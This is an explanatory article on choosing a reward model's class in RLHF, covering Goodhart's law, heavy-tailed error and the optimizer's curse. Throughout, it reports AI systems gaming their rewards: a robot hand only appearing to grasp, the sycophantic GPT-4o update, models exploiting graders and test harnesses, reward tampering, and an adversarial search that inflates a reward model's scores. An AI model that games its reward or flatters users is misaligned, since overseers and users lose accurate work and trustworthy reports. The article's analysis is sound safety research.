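# Choosing the model class of a reward model: how optimising a proxy widens its gap from the true objective

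## Reward models, model classes and the true objective

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response or a course of action. AI developers use it in place of the people whose judgement it imitates. A chatbot or a robot controller produces far more behaviour during training than anyone could pay people to mark, so people judge a small share of it and the reward model scores the rest. The system in training, called the policy, then shifts towards whatever scores well. That score is only a proxy reward. The true objective is what the designers or users actually want, which they can judge case by case but cannot write down in full. Where the proxy differs from the true objective depends largely on the model class, the set of functions from which training picks the reward model, which developers choose early in the design.

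### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. Many of its early successes came in games, where the reward can be based on the score, as in Atari games, or on who wins, as in board games. Most tasks have neither a score nor a winner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designer would have to express "clean" as a formula over sensor readings, and a simple formula often produces behaviour that maximises it without satisfying the designer. Having a person reward every action is also impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

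They learned the reward function from human comparisons. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict the picks, and the policy learned to maximise the network's output. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons also made learning easier on the robotics tasks, where the scale of the rewards varied so much that predicting scores directly worked much worse. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

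Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separated learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it, but Leike and colleagues argue that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation. Language models have since become the main application. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a pipeline that still has the same core.

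### From comparisons to an optimised policy

The pipeline is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written answers to produce the reference policy, the starting point for the later steps. Labellers then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the labellers' choices. Finally, developers optimise the policy against the reward model.

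The usual scorer is itself a language model. Developers remove its final output layer, which would predict the next word, and put in its place a linear "head" that turns the model's internal representation of prompt and response into one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. To connect that number with the labels they need an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

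P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The probability of preferring A depends only on how far its reward exceeds B's. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs, with A the response that the labeller chose:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that positions change and the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer. Suppose a reward model scores it 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1.5),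 or about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the labeller had preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores strongly towards each other.

Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The assumption that one number per response explains people's choices has limits, which matter when deciding how expressive a reward must be. Christiano and colleagues already relaxed this assumption by allowing for a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

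The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This changes the distribution of responses users receive without changing the policy's parameters. The standard measure of that change is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y from the optimised policy π, where π₀ is the reference policy. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n nats, a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses to place its experiments on a common scale. The divergence is 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.84 for sixteen and only 5.9 for a thousand.

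Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in many small updates, and can move it much further. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

maximise: average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number τ sets how heavily the objective penalises distance from the reference policy. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(x, y)/τ), so optimisation magnifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers equally often. With τ = 1, the 1.5-point difference in reward moves the odds to about 4.5 to 1. With τ = 0.1, the odds exceed three million to one. If half a point of the difference is a mistake in the reward model, that mistake alone multiplies the odds by 1.6 when τ = 1 and by 148 when τ = 0.1.

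### Four decisions that fix a model class

The PRISM label doesn't record why the labeller preferred the winning answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious. A function that rewards any one of these qualities fits the label. Which function training produces depends on the other labels and on the model class. Developers set the model class, knowingly or not, through four decisions.

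One part of choosing a model class is choosing the reward model's inputs. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model received only the four most recent observations, so training could not have made it reward something that depended on events a minute earlier. Similarly, a scorer that receives only a coding assistant's final message cannot verify whether the assistant ran the tests that the message reports.

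Reward models also differ in what they output. Most commonly, the output is a single number for the whole response, but Lambert describes several other forms in *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF. An outcome reward model gives a probability of correctness at every token (a word or piece of a word). A process reward model marks each step of a solution as incorrect, neutral or correct. A general language model can also act as a judge and give its verdict in words.

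The third decision is the reward model's size. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same task. Size also determines how many features the final head receives. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Finally, constraints exclude functions that the architecture could otherwise express. If developers freeze the pretrained layers and train only the head, fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences between features. Christiano and colleagues trained whole networks but penalised large weights, tuning the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. They also averaged an ensemble of networks.

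Each decision trades expressiveness (how many different objectives the class can represent) against tractability (how little data and computation it takes to learn a function from the class, optimise against it and inspect it). A class is realisable if it contains the true objective and misspecified if it does not. Leike and colleagues argue briefly that a suitable reward function exists. If any behaviour avoids all the failures that the designers fear, then a function that rewards only such behaviour will make the optimal policy behave that way. The argument does not show that a given class contains that function, or that a realistic number of labels could identify it. The most expressive class is a lookup table with an entry for every possible case. It can represent any objective, but it needs unlimited data from the right distribution because it does not generalise.

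### Where the gap comes from

Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, pointed out that RLHF approximates what people want in several successive steps, and that any of these steps can add to the gap between what developers intend and what they get. Separating four sources of this gap helps when choosing a model class, because the choice affects them very differently.

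Two of them fall out of a simple subtraction. Write L(f) for the expected Bradley–Terry loss of a scorer f on comparisons of the kind it trained on. Let f̂ be the scorer that training produced, f₁ the best scorer in the class, and f₀ the best scorer of any kind. Then:

L(f̂) − L(f₀) = [L(f₁) − L(f₀)] + [L(f̂) − L(f₁)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which only a change of model class can remove, however many labels the developers collect. The second is the estimation error, which comes from learning from finite and noisy labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves an upper bound on the estimation error for bounded rewards and independently drawn comparisons. A larger class generally lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, since more candidate functions fit the same labels. Pretraining complicates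 this tradeoff. Leike and colleagues suggested that a model that has already learned concepts close to human intentions, such as fairness or cooperation, may need far less feedback than one that starts from nothing. In that case, a larger model need not require more labels.

That subtraction does not include the true objective. The scorer f₀ is the best predictor of the labels, but the labels may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version validated nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of the same course that the training included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and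 thumbs-down clicks, and that this signal overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and testers in live comparisons had preferred the update.

When the labels are wrong, a more expressive class does not help and can do harm, because it fits the errors more closely. Disagreement between labellers is a partial exception. A model that also receives information about the labeller can represent several sets of preferences, whereas a model without that information would blend them. Liu and colleagues note that somebody must still decide which target to estimate: an average, one group's view, each user's own view, or some robust compromise.

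The fourth source is the shift in responses that optimisation causes. L is an average over the training comparisons, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both move the policy towards high-scoring responses that may be rare or absent in those comparisons. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect when they gathered all comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 experiment with a starker result, in which researchers took the best of several fully trained Atari reward models, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed. The reward model had worked well with the agent it was trained alongside, so much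 of its failure came from the new agent visiting different states.

The choice of class affects how badly the scorer errs after the shift, though it cannot prevent the shift itself. Two classes can fit the training comparisons equally well but extrapolate in opposite directions. Developers can also address the shift through the data, by collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes or by reweighting the old ones towards responses that the current policy is likely to give. The 2025 paper extends its bound to cover this reweighting. Theory has begun to account for the shift explicitly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes separate terms for the shift, the finite sample of prompts and responses, and the approximation developers use to compute the KL penalty.

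In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower the true objective, the policy does improve at what it is trained on, but the proxy is a faulty measure of the true objective. The distinction is sound for the policy but less clear for the reward model, which is failing to generalise when it misjudges the policy's new responses. The reward model's class matters because it affects how well the model generalises.

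### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in 1975, when he wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and Gao and colleagues applied all four to reward models.

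Random error alone can cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that raise it. When labellers make random mistakes and the reward model learns some of them, best-of-n sampling will favour responses whose scores those mistakes inflate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since with independent, normally distributed noise the true value still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore inferred that the decline they measured in the true value required either a different kind of noise or another mechanism.

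They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

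Manheim and Garrabrant further divide the extremal variant into model insufficiency and change of regime, and this is the most useful distinction in their scheme for choosing a model class. In model insufficiency, the learned relationship is too simple or rests on too few observations, as when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are small in the observed range. A richer class can help if the data reveal the missing terms. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, so even a scorer that has learned the observed region perfectly will fail on the other side.

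Causal Goodhart can also involve answer length, but for a different reason. Informative answers may tend to be long even though length itself doesn't improve them. A reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality will then reward padding, which adds no information. More comparisons of the same kind may not expose the mistake, since length and quality go together in all of them, but pairs that differ only in length would.

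Adversarial Goodhart arises when another agent with different goals manipulates the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Training a policy on a proxy reward creates much the same incentive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones. Lambert's lecture now describes models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. Some of these exploits use an error in the reward function, which a better reward model could in principle correct. Others interfere with the process that computes the reward, which Leike and colleagues call reward tampering. The remedy for these may be to secure the software, hardware and feedback around the reward model.

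## Estimating how much of a high score is error

Regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random error, is simple enough to calculate. The calculation gives a baseline: how much of a winning response's score a developer should put down to error even when nothing worse than noise is at work. Write the proxy reward of a response as

U = V + Z

where V is the response's true value and Z is the reward model's error on it. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring a response twice does not average the error away. Z is random only in the sense that it differs from one response to the next. The highest score in a batch usually owes something both to real quality and to a large error, even if the errors average zero across the batch.

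### The real share of a high score

Suppose that V and Z are independent and normally distributed. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so we can set both averages to zero under the reference policy. A developer sees a score of u and wants to know the average true value of responses with that score.

Take the quantity V − sU, for some number s. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − s × (Var(V) + Var(Z)), which is zero for exactly one value of s. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so at that value the score carries no information about V − sU, whose average stays at zero. It follows that

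average of V when U = u: s × u, where s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues give the same identity and prove that it also holds approximately when the error is not normally distributed but stays within a narrow range. The number s is both the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses and, on average, the fraction of a high score that is real.

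If both variances equal 1, s is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling gives an average score of about 2.50. The winner's average true value is half of that, 1.25, at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. Best-of-1000 sampling gives an average score of about 4.58 and an average true value of about 2.29, at 5.91 nats. The true value and the gap between score and true value therefore both grow from 1.25 to 2.29.

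The table repeats the calculation for other error variances, with Var(V) fixed at 1.

| Error variance | Real share of a high score | Best-of-16: score | Best-of-16: true value | Best-of-1000: score | Best-of-1000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 2.04 | 1.53 | 3.74 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.53 | 0.88 | 6.48 | 1.62 |

With the noisiest reward model, the samples that best-of-n selects have the highest scores but the lowest true value. A developer who compared two reward models by these scores would choose the wrong one. But in every row, more selection still raises the true value, so noise of this kind cannot explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

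Developers never observe Z, but they can estimate s. They can score a random sample of the policy's responses, have people rate the same responses on a numerical scale, and fit a straight line that predicts the rating from the score. The slope of the line estimates s, the number of points of true value to expect for each point of score. Random mistakes by the raters make the slope less precise but don't bias it. If the raters share the biases of the labellers whose judgements trained the reward model, the slope will be too high.

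An OpenAI post on best-of-n sampling describes a way to measure the effect of selection directly, without the normal assumption. Each of N responses gets a proxy score and a rating on the true objective. The estimate takes the top-scoring response from every subset of n and averages their ratings. With four responses and n = 2, there are six subsets. The best-scoring response scores highest in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so their ratings receive weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same ratings can be reused for every n up to N. However, the method covers only modest amounts of optimisation. In OpenAI's summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to go as far.

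### The optimizer's curse and its remedy

The same effect appears whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in decision analysis, where a firm might rank projects by estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than estimated, because the choice favours projects that the analysis overrated.

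Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration has three options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart. It is 0.54 at a separation of 1.0, according to their 2007 correction (the original paper gave 0.22), and 0.07 at a separation of 3.0. Best-of-n sampling is close to the case of equally good options when one policy writes many answers of similar quality to the same prompt.

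Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the optimizer's curse with Bayesian estimates. The analyst states a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, computes the expected true value of each option given its estimate, and ranks the options by that value. With a normal prior and normal errors, the expected true value is s × u. This is the same formula as the regression identity, and it shrinks each estimate towards the prior average.

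Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the estimates of true value but doesn't change their ranking, so best-of-n picks the same response. In reinforcement learning, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. Shrinkage changes which response ranks first only when the reward model is more reliable on some responses than on others. Suppose one response scores 3.0 on a subject where the error variance is 3, and another scores 2.0 on a subject where it is 1/3. With Var(V) = 1, the expected true values are 0.75 and 1.50, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. An ordinary scalar reward model doesn't output an error variance, so this correction needs either a model that outputs more than a single score or an ensemble.

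Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the share s in a related setting. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, producing four candidates at a time, and kept a candidate if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. They also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate was real, depending on the model and task. Multiplying the measured advantages by an estimate of s brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the held-out figure, compared with an error of 5.0 points without the adjustment.

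However, better forecasts did not produce better systems. In the complete runs, neither a Bayesian acceptance rule nor a rule that confirmed each winner on separate items beat simply keeping the best scorer. The noise in these runs came from small test sets, so adding items reduced it. A reward model, by contrast, repeats the same error when it scores the same output again, so reducing that error would take more or better training data.

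A more general form of shrinkage, Tweedie's formula, drops the assumption that true values are normal but keeps normal errors:

average of V when U = u: u + Var(Z) × (slope of the log density of scores at u)

*SAGE* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts, uses the normal special case to correct its headline gain of 29.4%. In the upper tail the density falls, so the slope is negative and the formula shrinks high scores. If the tail falls slowly, as a power law does, the slope approaches zero and the formula treats an extreme score as almost entirely real. This is right when the errors are normal, because only an exceptional response could then score so high, but exactly wrong when the slow-falling tail comes from the errors themselves.

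### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails, while the normal distribution and all bounded distributions have light ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects the true objective at all can depend on whether the tail is heavy or light.

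Their central theorem concerns a proxy reward with a heavy upper tail under the reference policy. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Make responses that score above t more likely, until their total probability is c/t, and scale down all others to compensate.
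2. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t.
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore drives the divergence towards zero, while the gain stays at c or more.

For example, let the probability of scoring above t be 1/t³, and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, 1% of the new policy's responses score above t, and the average reward rises by more than 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, only one response in 100,000 scores above t, and the same gain requires about 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

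The construction carries over to language models because the only randomness in generating text comes from sampling the tokens. Each token is added to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of complete responses can be produced by some choice of token probabilities.

If the true value has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. Kwa and colleagues combine the two results to show that when the proxy is the sum of a light-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their average true value approaches that of the reference policy. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the true value ends up no worse than where it started. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail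 of the error is critical. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed weight on the KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will probably both grow, so real improvement is still possible. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence near a target. In those setups, once the reward is very large, making a policy's rare exploits more extreme increases the reward more than keeping its ordinary answers good.

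One experiment induced this failure in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. An ordinary reward model served as the true objective, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later it wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can find such policies, at least when someone has planted an easy exploit.

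### Why light-tailed error is safer

The result reverses when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true value has a light tail and no upper bound. Their clearest argument replaces the penalty with a simpler kind of optimisation that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold t. This argument requires a slightly stronger condition on the error: the probability that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, must approach zero as t grows. The normal distribution satisfies this condition.

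For any level c, a response whose true value is below c needs an error greater than t − c to pass the threshold, while a response whose true value is above c + 1 can pass with an error one point smaller. Under the condition, the chance of the larger error shrinks towards zero relative to the chance of the smaller one as t rises. Among the responses that pass, those below c therefore become vanishingly rare relative to those above c + 1. Since c can be any number, the average true value of the responses that pass grows without limit.

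With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as an error above 5. Under the 1/t³ tail, an error above 100 is only 1.03 times as likely as an error above 101, so a point of real quality gives almost no advantage in reaching a high score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, and meets a regularity condition, the average true value of the responses that pass the threshold approaches the average of all responses as the threshold rises.

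They also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In most of the simulations, the true value had a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, so s was 0.8 and the proxy looked good by the variance measure. With normal error, the winner's true value rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student's t error, it rose and then fell. The fall began at around n = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations and at around 100,000 in the sixth. Lévy-distributed error has such a heavy tail that selection never produced a significant gain.

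A developer who knows only s therefore cannot tell how far it is safe to optimise. The simulations also show that heavy-tailed error can spoil best-of-n, even though best-of-n cannot carry out the theorem's construction. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, whereas the construction with t = 1,000 made some responses ten million times as likely.

### What a bounded reward fixes

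The construction relies on ever-higher reward thresholds, so it fails if the reward model's output must lie within a fixed range. By a standard inequality, the average reward can then rise by at most the width of the range times √(KL/2). For scores between 0 and 10, a policy at 0.0003 nats can gain no more than 0.12 points, whereas the unbounded example gained more than 10. Developers can bound the output by clipping it or passing it through a sigmoid, which makes this one of the easiest constraints to put on a model class.

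The bound has to apply to the score of each response. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward instead does not help. A policy can then raise the average so high, with almost no KL divergence, that the function is nearly at its maximum and further improvement would barely increase it.

A strictly increasing bounding function also leaves the order of responses unchanged, so best-of-n chooses the same response, with the same error. In reinforcement learning, an overrated response stays overrated, but it can no longer outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. If the true objective is heavy-tailed, a bound introduces another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

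Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran the reverse experiment. They raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the result. This stretches the tail but preserves the order, so the modified reward model agrees with human comparisons exactly as often as the original. With the stretched scores and a KL penalty, the policy's rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Accuracy on pairs, the usual test of a reward model, therefore cannot detect how heavy the tail is, even though reinforcement learning depends on it.

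### Measured tails

Nobody can directly observe the errors of a real reward model, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores to judge whether the errors are heavy-tailed. A light-tailed score is good evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce one only if the true value had a heavy tail that cancelled it. They examined an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

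They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots and applied the Hill estimator, which measures how far the highest scores spread out on a logarithmic scale. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate settles at a constant as the number of top scores included varies. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than normal and one outlier. The Llama texts matter more because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens.

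Sampling reveals little about very rare responses, so the researchers also searched for them with an adversarial method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. It adjusted token sequences for 1,000 steps to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search thus found nothing like the enormous rewards at small KL divergence that the theorem requires. But it covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a stronger search might find such rewards.

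The sample size also limits the estimate. Keeping only the top 1 in 16,000 responses produces a distribution with a KL divergence of 9.7 nats from the original policy, and a sample of 16,000 contains on average one response in that top fraction. The sample therefore provides almost no evidence about a policy that has moved further.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models still often look approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. But they also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, by feeding the reward model raw token sequences without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises making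 a few responses vastly more likely more heavily, reduced both effects.

This shows that there are high-scoring regions that ordinary sampling would miss, so a reassuring histogram from the start of training is weak evidence about the end of training. It does not establish the theorem's premise, which concerns the tail under the reference policy rather than under an attacker.

The shape of the tail also varies between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated it for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a wide range. They scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail in their results means that many responses score near the maximum, unlike the heavy tail in the theorem. Their result is still a reason to examine prompts separately, since pooling them can hide the ones on which selection is risky. They warn that the Hill estimate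 is noisy with fewer than 50 responses to a prompt.

### When error depends on true value

Together, the light-tailed theorem and the light-tailed measurements predict that overoptimisation should not happen, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the independence assumption is false. They acknowledge that a better search might also find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the OpenAI models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy tails.

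Independence is a strong assumption, because it requires the reward model to make the same kinds of error on excellent answers as on poor ones. The guarantee for light tails needs it, though the construction with heavy tails does not. Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that it is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of true value. In their example, the true value V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model is perfect on the best responses. But an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one with none. At high thresholds, nearly all the responses that pass therefore have a true value of at most 1. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the average true value of those responses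 would grow without limit as the threshold rose, so making the reward model more accurate on the best and worst responses removes the guarantee.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the regression identity to dependent errors. If V and Z are jointly normal with covariance C, the real share of a high score becomes

(Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(Z) + 2C)

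This share is negative only if C is below −Var(V), which means the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated. Such a reward model would fail any reasonable test before anyone optimised against it. If the true value and the error are jointly normal, the expected true value changes linearly with the proxy score, so it cannot rise and then fall. A rise and fall requires the relationship between the proxy and the true value to change between ordinary and extreme responses.

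Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a harmful case, in which the true value follows an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and the worst responses have the largest errors. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives the average true value to its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Which responses have the largest errors can therefore matter as much as how large those errors get.

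Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy which seeks out high errors may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. This can happen when the model class leaves out an attribute that people care about. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a minimal example of a misspecified class, in which a straight line is fitted to nonlinear outcomes. The line can be almost perfectly accurate on past data, but the option it ranks highest has an actual value of zero. Random assignment in the past data and sample splitting do not prevent this failure, because the line is accurate only where the past data lie.

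## Finding out what the model class leaves out

More data would not have fixed that straight line, and it cannot fix a reward model whose class leaves out something people care about. Independent random error with a light tail makes optimisation less efficient but still worthwhile, whereas an omission can make further optimisation harmful. Developers therefore need to look for omissions before training.

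A reward model can leave out an attribute because its input lacks the relevant information, or because no function in its model class maps that information to the right score.

### Why optimisation uses up what the proxy omits

How much harm an omission does depends on whether the policy can sacrifice the missing attribute to gain something the proxy rewards. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a world with several attributes that people value and a proxy that depends on only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is always better, that a resource limit prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and that each has a lowest possible value. The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as the limit allows.

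Their example is a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and the optimiser treats the two attributes in each pair alike. The table shows what happens as the optimiser raises the proxy.

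| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much, so the trade is a good one. By the third row, the same gain reduces diversity by seven times as much. The proxy does not include this loss, so the optimiser keeps trading diversity for revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true value ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

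The loss in the table is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers unlimited losses. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. This holds if and only if, for every level of true value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Changing the world far enough in any direction must therefore lead to a state that is either infeasible or low in true value. Diminishing returns and rising costs usually produce this pattern.

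Without that condition, harm is no longer guaranteed. If gaining a point of revenue always lowered diversity by one point but added as much true value as two points of diversity, the true value would keep rising for as long as the optimiser traded diversity for revenue.

Preventing the policy from trading omitted attributes for included ones also removes the harm. If every omitted attribute must stay at its starting level, a proxy that values the included attributes correctly at those levels rises and falls exactly with the true value. This constraint is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed.

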